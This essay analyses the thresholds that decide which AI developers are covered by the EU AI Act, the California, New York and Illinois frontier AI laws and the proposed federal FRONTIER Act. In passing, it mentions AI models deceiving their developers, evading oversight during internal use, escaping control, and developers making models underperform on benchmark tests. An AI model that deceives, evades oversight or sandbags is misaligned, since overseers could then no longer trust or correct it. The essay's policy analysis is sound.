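In 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold, together with a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to tell national governments its intentions on 18 September. In February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026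 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the internal document that gave designation a low priority did include a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

By 9 April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. There was no sign of a change that autumn, and Uuk's account of the November meeting of the AI Board, where national governments discuss the act, doesn't mention one.

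Dated counts of the models above the threshold are scarce, and the last firm one is about twenty at the end of 2024. If the number grows by the same percentage every year from there, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 would imply about 45 to 78 at the end of 2026. This is only an interpolation, but it fits Bertuzzi's "tens". The legal count should also be lower than the number of product releases, because the Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one pretraining run as a single model.

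It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower the threshold, because the better algorithms and more efficient hardware mentioned in Article 51(3) can call for opposite changes. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the Commission would have to lower the threshold below 10²³ operations to keep covering an ability that needed 10²⁵ three years earlier. That is below the level at which it usually starts to call a model general-purpose. Cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed any fixed threshold, so the Commission would have to raise it to keep the number of covered developers small.

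The act's definition supports covering only a small group of models, since it refers to the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of danger. France and Germany's request therefore had some basis in the law, whatever their motive. A higher threshold would reflect the state of the art if the leading models all used much more than 10²⁵ operations in training.

Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute suggests there may be little room to raise the compute threshold. If the Commission had raised it to 10²⁶, most of the Claude models from 2026 would probably have fallen outside the presumption, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one. Meanwhile, a less efficient developer's mediocre model might have stayed above the threshold, since no single number can separate the best models from average ones when their training compute overlaps.

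### Is a review overdue?

Under the steelmakers' ruling, a legislature may begin with an imperfect line only if it reviews the line at reasonable intervals. The emissions directive set a review deadline about three years after its adoption, but Article 51(3) sets no date. The act provides for a yearly check of its list of high-risk uses, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission published its first review of that list and the list of banned practices in May 2026.

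Judged by elapsed time alone, the Commission is not late. At the start of December 2026, the act had been in force for 28 months, and fines for these providers had been possible for only four. But a reasonable interval should depend on how fast the facts change. Steelworks changed little between 2003 and 2006, whereas developers' training methods, improving sixfold a year, became about 65 times more efficient in the act's first 28 months.

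A court would probably still side with the Commission for now. The Commission must review the threshold but may decide to keep it, and it has been discussing the question since at least 2025. A court might rule against the Commission if, several years from now, a provider with an average model failed to rebut the presumption and the Commission could not explain why the threshold was still 10²⁵.

The Commission is well placed to give that explanation because providers must report their compute estimates to two significant figures when they notify it. It can compare these estimates with benchmark scores to see how well the 10²⁵ threshold still identifies the leading models. Publishing the comparison without company names would reveal few trade secrets, and it would give courts the kind of evidence that the legislature had to produce in the steelmakers' case.

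### The case for keeping 10²⁵

Legal certainty is mainly an argument against lowering the threshold. Developers plan training runs and reserve chips months in advance, so a stable threshold helps them know their duties. But raising it would only remove duties, and a transition period could protect companies from sudden changes in either direction.

Wider oversight is a better reason for the lower threshold. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers the companies that follow the leaders for about fifteen months longer than one of 10²⁶. With the higher threshold, a follower could fall below it as soon as its methods were slightly better than the leader's had been.

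Models just above the threshold are also becoming more capable. An average model from 2026 may do things that no model could do when legislators chose the threshold, and any danger from those abilities remains even if a competitor's model is more capable. This is a good argument for regulating by a fixed level of danger, but the act targets the most advanced models, so a provider that is clearly behind the leaders can argue that the law was not written for its model.

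That provider's complaint is that the act treats different situations alike. If dozens of models exceed the threshold, only some can be among the most advanced, yet all their providers have the same four duties. The Commission can reply, as the EU could for online platforms, that the measures should be proportionate to each model's risks, so a weaker model should need less work. But some costs don't shrink much, because every provider needs people who can run adversarial tests, handle incident reports and protect the model against theft.

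Having many providers above the threshold also affects enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, because only about 35 people worked on enforcement. That is sensible with so few staff, but it creates a second, unpublished threshold above 10²⁵. An average provider that obeys the law then pays for duties that a similar competitor may be able to ignore without much risk.

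It would probably be better to keep 10²⁵ as the notification threshold and make it easier for weaker models to lose the systemic-risk classification. Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add benchmarks. It could publish a benchmark score twice a year, based on the leading models at the time, and remove the classification from any model that falls well below it, including older ones. Developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, so the AI Office would have to run the tests itself or hire an independent evaluator.

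## Revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

Under the EU's AI Act, a start-up whose model exceeds the compute threshold has the same four duties as Google. The laws in California, New York and Illinois set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of their duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Two companies with equally dangerous models can therefore have very different duties if only one of them exceeds the revenue threshold.

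### Two tiers in California

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), aims to reduce "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

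A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and so on;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt;
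- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk;
- not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner, so a technology giant can't avoid this tier by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. A large frontier developer must also:

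- write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects its models from theft;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company;
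- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Employees of smaller frontier developers can still sue over retaliation.

In the statute's findings, legislators say they want to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They add that these companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need more legislation. This is a sensible reason to spare a company that is both small and behind the frontier, but it doesn't justify sparing one that has little revenue and one of the best models in the world.

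Legislators settled on the $500 million threshold late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. To address opponents' concerns, legislators raised the threshold, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Audits would probably have been the most expensive requirement in the bill, so dropping them removed the best reason for a high revenue threshold.

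### How New York gave up its spending test

New York originally used a different test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Its duties applied to any "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models.

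At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the main threshold. The clause would therefore have covered distilled models well below that threshold, but mainly those of companies that had already spent $100 million. A newcomer that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had no duties, because it would have spent far less than $100 million and so would not have been a large developer.

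Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the $100 million cost condition and the clause on distilled models. It also replaces the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test and cuts the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

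The cost condition, like the one in SB 1047, would have exempted more and more models as computing became cheaper, so dropping it was an improvement. Dropping the spending test is harder to defend. A developer that has spent $150 million on training and earns $20 million a year would have had every duty under the original act, but has only the basic ones under the amended act.

Hochul's stated objection, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That doesn't explain why the test changed from computing costs to revenue, because $100 million in computing costs is about as specific as $500 million in revenue. A better explanation is that New York wanted to match California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute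 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the California text replaced much of the original bill. Companies benefit from having one definition in both states, but the fact that New York copied California's threshold is not evidence that the threshold is right.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 uses the same two tiers as California and is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must have them.

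Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's transparency duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, but is not required to decide whether the model is safe.

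The three laws now differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties, and in what large developers must file and pay for.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who pays the supervising agency's costs | The state | Large developers | Large developers |
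| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What revenue measures

SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a large frontier developer so that it covers "well-resourced" developers, which implies that the $500 million revenue threshold is a proxy for the ability to pay. Revenue is a poor proxy for AI start-ups because money raised from investors is not revenue. An investor's own revenue is not counted either if the investor lacks control, since it is then not an affiliate. A laboratory could therefore raise $3 billion from minority shareholders and still fall below the threshold.

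Revenue is also a rough indicator of reach, since a company with more paying customers usually has more users. But gross revenue includes everything the company and its affiliates sell, so a furniture chain that trained one frontier model for its own designers would be a large frontier developer. A popular free chatbot, meanwhile, might earn almost nothing.

The revenue figure also lags, because it covers the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $20 million in 2026, released a very successful model in January 2027 and earned $900 million that year would become large on 1 January 2028. Under the engrossed Illinois text, it would then have 90 days before the audit duty began, so almost fifteen months could pass between the release and that duty. However, using the previous year's revenue lets a developer know its tier before it starts training.

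It also seems doubtful that the revenue test identifies the companies with the strongest incentive to race. Companies with large revenues have a market to protect, but a start-up that must impress investors before its money runs out may be in a greater hurry and may care less about its reputation.

A revenue threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If a company with $1 billion in revenue buys the $3 billion laboratory, the laboratory moves into the upper tier and the additional duties apply to its model, even though the model hasn't changed. The case for a revenue threshold is stronger when the aim is to supervise companies and how they are run, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed for large developers. These three laws mix the two approaches, defining the danger by the model but assigning most of the duties by the company.

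### When a smaller company can fairly have fewer duties

The European judges in the steelmakers' case accepted a purely practical reason for excluding chemical plants, so ability to bear the cost could presumably be an objective justification too. But it needs a closer look, because it doesn't justify every difference in treatment.

If two developers have equally dangerous models, an audit prevents about as much harm at one as at the other. It also costs them about the same if it is mostly a fixed cost. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, then, either both should be audited or neither should. If one developer has less money, that matters only if the cost would drive it out of business or discourage similar companies from entering the market.

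Some evidence suggests that fixed compliance costs can do this. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems, and a Harvard Kennedy School analysis in which tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs turned a 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. If nothing else changed, the start-up's compliance costs rose from 10% of its revenue to 30%. These figures concern regulation in general, not the three frontier laws, which impose no requirements on most start-ups.

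A start-up that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations also differs from the one in the Harvard analysis. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, an invented figure. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $600 million and 10% for one that earns $20 million. But at one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run at the threshold costs $100 million, and the audit would add 2% to that. A company that can pay for the training can almost certainly pay for the audit, though this will become less true as computing gets cheaper and poorer companies cross the threshold.

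### Two developers, duty by duty

Two developers could have equally capable models, both trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even though one had $600 million in revenue last year and the other had $20 million in revenue and billions from investors.

| Duty | $600 million in revenue | $20 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes, but no fine |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes, but no fine |
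| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, but no fine |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Report on risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| File a statement and share the agency's costs (New York, Illinois) | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois) | Yes | No |

Treating developers differently by revenue is easiest to defend for the audit. Even a well-funded start-up may have few staff to guide auditors through its records, so it would be reasonable to give it a year or two to prepare. Exempting lower-revenue developers from sharing the agency's costs is also defensible, because the charge raises money and does little to make a particular model safer. A fee that rose with revenue would match ability to pay even better than an exemption.

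The safety framework is a harder case because following one properly takes skilled people and many tests. But SB 53 doesn't set standards for the framework's content. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A start-up could write ten pages where a large company writes a hundred, so the burden already adjusts to the company's size. A start-up whose model is as capable as a large rival's should at least be able to explain how it would notice that the model could help someone build a weapon.

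Exempting the start-up from reporting on internal use makes even less sense, because the duty matters most for this kind of company. It covers risks such as a model evading oversight while it works inside the company. A laboratory that has no product yet may use its best model only internally, which leaves it with no revenue and therefore below the threshold.

The difference in how the laws treat incidents is the hardest to justify. Both developers must report them, and a report takes little work. New York requires the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Yet only the larger company can be fined for failing to report. A $1 million fine would be 5% of the start-up's revenue and under 0.2% of its rival's. That is a good reason to set a lower maximum for the start-up but a poor one to exempt it from fines,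 especially as all three laws already adjust the amount to the severity of the violation.

The acts leave other laws in force, so a start-up that hid an incident might still face lawsuits from the people it harmed. But victims may not know whom to sue if the incident stays secret, and some incidents have no victims yet. For example, a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. Officials most need to hear about such an incident before anyone is hurt.

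### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

The revenue test applies only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. If a company with $10 billion in revenue has never trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, none of the three laws applies to it, however capable its models are. A start-up that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations to build an equally good model would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The start-up would have more duties than the richer, more efficient company, which is hard to justify by either danger or ability to pay.

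A company that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to its models above that threshold. Its safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports can leave out a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but don't require it. This matters in practice because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the December disclosure by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

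California's whistleblower rules cover "foundation models", a term with no minimum compute, so safety staff at a frontier developer are protected when they report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model. California could extend incident reporting in the same way with a small change to the text. The compute threshold would still determine which companies the law covers, but a covered company would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models.

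### Reviewing the definitions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, and SB 53 was meant to put the report into practice. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, intended to reduce serious risks without neglecting innovation. In comments on the draft, the legal research group LawAI agreed with the working group that policy should be proportionate and narrow, and that governments need to update thresholds over time. LawAI added that thresholds are easy to criticise because any number is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66.

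The comparison with speed limits is a fair defence of setting the threshold at $500 million rather than $490 million, but it doesn't justify the choice of revenue as the measure. Speed is closely connected to the danger of a crash, whereas a limit based on the driver's income would need a different justification.

In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They describe the law's purpose as generating evidence about those risks for later policy. If so, leaving out a well-funded frontier laboratory also deprives officials of what they could have learned from it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right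 starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure also costs less than an audit, so a legislator who agrees with Bailey has less reason to limit it to rich companies.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027, and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue meets these criteria better for listed companies, which publish audited accounts, than for private ones.

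The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power. New York and Illinois also require yearly reports with any recommended updates, with the first due in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. California has a firmer timetable for review than the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission can itself change the Act's compute threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which argues for SB 53 over SB 1047, says SB 53's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

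The revenue test will probably matter more over time. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, an alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That would be growth of almost 90% a year. The forecast counts models, so the number of developers should be smaller, and it may be too high if companies keep improving models without more compute. Still, when a training run costs $100 million, most companies that can afford one are rich. Once it costs $10 million, many developers above the compute threshold will have modest revenue, and the $500 million line will determine which of them have most of the duties.

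By then some of those developers will be small companies with average models, the group California said it wanted to spare. The exemption will suit them, but it will still be a poor fit for a start-up at the frontier. Lawmakers could address this by, for example, counting a developer as large if it had $500 million in revenue or had spent more than a set amount on computing power in the past year. This would restore part of New York's original test.

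### Would an American court object?

An equal protection challenge to the revenue test would probably fail. American courts normally judge business regulation by rational basis review, and *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) is the leading example of how lenient that review can be. Oklahoma had barred opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses without a prescription from an ophthalmologist or optometrist, but it exempted shops that sold ready-made glasses. The Supreme Court upheld the law against the opticians' claim of unequal treatment, reasoning that legislators may address the part of a problem that seems most urgent and leave the rest for later. It suggested that ready-made glasses might be a small trade in Oklahoma, or might raise different problems, but it did not require the state to prove either.

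A judge could defend the $500 million threshold just as easily. Legislators might have thought that large companies reach more people, can better afford to comply, or should be regulated first. Even the lack of a fine for small developers that hide incidents would probably survive review, since legislators could have believed that a fine might ruin a start-up. The European judges in the steelmakers' case at least expected the legislature to show which criteria it had used. In California, the record would include a committee analysis according to which legislators raised the threshold to satisfy the bill's opponents. That might trouble a European court, but an American court applying *Lee Optical* could ignore it and rely on any plausible reason.

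The companies best placed to sue also have little desire to do so. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. A start-up in the lower tier has nothing to gain from a ruling that it should have the same duties as those companies.

Critics have put more weight on other parts of the Constitution. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk violating the limits on how much a state may burden interstate trade. It says these laws impose costs far beyond the state's borders and burden even small developers with no ties to the state. The complaint about small developers has little force against these three laws, because a developer below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under them, and one above that threshold with modest revenue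 has only the basic ones. The complaint about costs beyond the state's borders applies mainly to large developers, which must follow three slightly different laws for the same model.

A large developer might do better with a free speech argument, because the laws require it to publish its views on the dangers of its products. American judges are often stricter about compelled speech than about ordinary business rules, though they tend to allow requirements to disclose plain facts. If a court applied a stricter test, California would have to explain why the public needs a safety framework from one company and not from another with an equally dangerous model. A reason that a judge could merely imagine would no longer be enough.

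## Federal proposals in 2026 to regulate the largest AI companies

The laws in California, New York and Illinois use a company's revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would consider a company's spending on AI development as well as its revenue. Congress had not passed it or any competing bill by early December.

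### The case for regulating companies

The argument for a spending threshold predates the bill by a year. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that a frontier AI law apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. American law already takes this approach in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

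They argue partly that training compute is becoming a worse measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that reasons before it answers, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

Compute is also getting harder to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, they would have to decide whether the computing that serves those customers counts as training. They would also have to decide whether a small model should be covered because a large covered model invented its design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer each of these questions in several reasonable ways. Two states with the same threshold might answer differently, so one would regulate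 a model that the other did not.

Their other main reason is that some dangers come from how a company works rather than from any one model. A company might discover a training method that would let others build a dangerous model cheaply, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A rule about guarding such secrets or watching for sabotage has to apply to the company. For those duties, two companies are comparable if they do the same kind of research, even if their latest models differ in size.

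Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, as a possible trigger. Because this spending includes research experiments as well as final training runs, a developer can't escape the threshold just by training its final models cheaply.

### Cheap dangerous models and giants that barely use AI

One objection to regulating only the largest AI companies is that a small company could also build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that only five to ten American companies make them. This answers the objection well for the first model to reach a new ability, but less well for later models, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

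How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier regulation mainly to give officials early evidence of new dangers, and a few leading companies are the best place to look for it. If the purpose is to stop anyone from releasing a model that helps people make weapons, a spending threshold misses the cheap copies and specialised biological models. Ball and Ramakrishnan set narrow systems aside, however, and do not claim to have a rule for them.

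The opposite worry is that a threshold will cover a large company that barely uses AI. This is a serious problem for revenue thresholds but a small one for spending thresholds, since a supermarket chain with huge sales may spend little on AI. Spending thresholds can still cover too many companies. A carmaker might spend $2 billion on self-driving software, which is AI development but has little to do with biological weapons or models that escape control. A law can exclude the carmaker by covering only companies that have also trained a large general-purpose model, but then it has to count compute again.

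### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Under the text introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company has no duties as a developer until it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Above that line, the duties depend on money, which the bill counts over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies:

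- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also publish and follow a safety framework, have an outside auditor check each year that they follow it, and report regularly on risks from internal use. They must register with the government and pay a fee.
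- **Very large frontier developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization".

The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own framework. The licensed organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reports at least every six months. A company in the middle tier could therefore pass every audit with a poor framework that met the federal minimum requirements.

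Five invented companies show how the tiers work. The dollar figures are totals for 36 months.

| Company | Model above 10²⁶? | Revenue | AI development spending | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | Yes | $30 billion | $40 billion | Very large |
| New laboratory with few sales | Yes | $60 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Laboratory with no product | Yes | None | $12 billion | Basic |
| Supermarket chain with one large model | Yes | $300 billion | $400 million | Basic |
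| Efficient market leader | No | $30 billion | $40 billion | None |

The state laws largely exempt companies like the new laboratory because their yearly revenue is far below the $500 million threshold. The federal bill would require the laboratory to have a safety framework, an annual audit and reports on internal use. The supermarket chain would stay in the basic tier despite its enormous sales. Both results match ability to pay and involvement in AI more closely than the results of a revenue test do.

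The bill's treatment of the laboratory with no product is harder to justify. That laboratory has spent four times as much as the new laboratory but has fewer duties, because the bill sets a revenue condition as well as a spending one. As under the state laws, the revenue condition exempts a rich company that may be using its best model only internally. Congress could fix this by dropping the condition for any company that spends above a certain amount.

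The bill uses compute to decide whether a company is covered and spending to decide how much it must do. An efficient market leader that stays below the compute threshold therefore has no duties, so the bill keeps the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Anthropic's 2026 models show that this gap exists in practice. As under the state laws, one larger training run would bring a company under the bill, but its framework would have to cover only the models above the threshold.

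### Improvements on the state laws, and new problems

The bill handles incidents more fairly than the state laws do, because courts could also fine smaller frontier developers for hiding them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the bill applies to every frontier developer. A start-up that hid an incident for ten days could face a $10 million fine, which might ruin it, but a court could impose less.

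The federal bill would also cover fast-growing companies sooner, because officials would work out a company's tier on the first day of each month rather than after the calendar year ends. In the earlier example of a start-up with a very successful model in January 2027, almost fifteen months could pass before the Illinois audit duty began. Under the federal bill, if the start-up had already spent $1 billion on AI and its revenue passed $50 million that month, it would count as large on 1 February. Once the bill's initial deadlines had passed, it would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, so the duties would begin about four months after the release.

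But spending is harder to verify than revenue. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but not on running it for customers, and many companies use the same chips for both. If a company buys $12 billion of chips and attributes 75% of the cost to development, it has spent $9 billion and is below the top tier, but attributing 85% would bring the total to $10.2 billion and put it in the top tier. As with Zalando's user count, the company has the records and an incentive to choose the lower figure.

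Because spending on security and evaluation counts toward the $1 billion threshold, safety work can push a developer over it. For example, a developer that spends $950 million on training and $60 million on protecting and testing its models crosses the threshold only because the second amount counts. Few companies would cut security to avoid an audit, but excluding those costs would remove the incentive to do so.

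The definition of an affiliate covers control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it might leave out a parent company that owns its laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, since it would let some large technology companies keep their revenue out of the calculation.

### A line that officials can only raise

The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. This is very close to the non-discrimination requirement. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, review the thresholds at least every two years, and publish the result with reasons.

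The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials could therefore exempt developers whose models turned out to be harmless, but could not extend the rules to developers of dangerous models below the thresholds. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations proved able to help a novice make a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law. In the steelmakers' case, the judges accepted an imperfect line partly because the legislature would review it. That justification is weaker here because the Under Secretary's review could only raise the thresholds.

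The July bill would also have limited what states could do about such gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the sponsors listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. A developer below the federal threshold might then have had no such duties under federal or state law.

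On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would instead make the federal rules a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. A state could then probably regulate a dangerous developer that the federal law had missed. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on independent verification organisations, sets no binding federal safety standards and lets the government block dangerous models. Neither account mentions a change to the spending tiers, so the July figures are the best available guide. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

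The sponsors had already changed the tiers once, extending the lightest duties to more companies and the heaviest duty to fewer. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a June draft set the tiers by revenue alone. For developers above the compute threshold, basic duties began at $50 million a year, and the safety framework and licensed audits began at $500 million. A company with $1 billion in yearly revenue would have needed a licensed assessor under that draft. It would not need one under the July bill, however much it spent, because three years of its revenue come to only $3 billion.

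### Stricter bills and less precise lines

Hashim and colleagues consider two newer bills to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards for models.

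The coverage of these bills is less clear than their powers. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as applying to advanced AI models, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act refer to "frontier labs" in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), but neither description includes a numerical threshold. Lawmakers can add one later, but where they set it matters more for these bills because the duties are heavier. A developer just above the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold has to publish a report and disclose incidents, whereas one just inside a licensing scheme might have to wait months while a competitor just outside it releases an equally capable model. An objective justification has to be proportionate, so the heavier duty needs a more accurate threshold.

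The SAFE AI Act would let officials require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which creates a problem if close rivals are exempt. Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of a rival, and officials hold the leader to half its normal speed for a year. The leader makes six months of progress while the rival makes twelve, so the two end the year level. If the rival is still exempt, the law has slowed one dangerous developer and left another free to overtake it. The limit therefore has to cover close rivals from the start, or at least before they catch up.

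The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system, but its revenue criterion could miss new models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. If each new model counts as a new system, none would be covered at release. If a whole product line counts as one system, an established company's new model would be covered at once, but a newcomer's would not.

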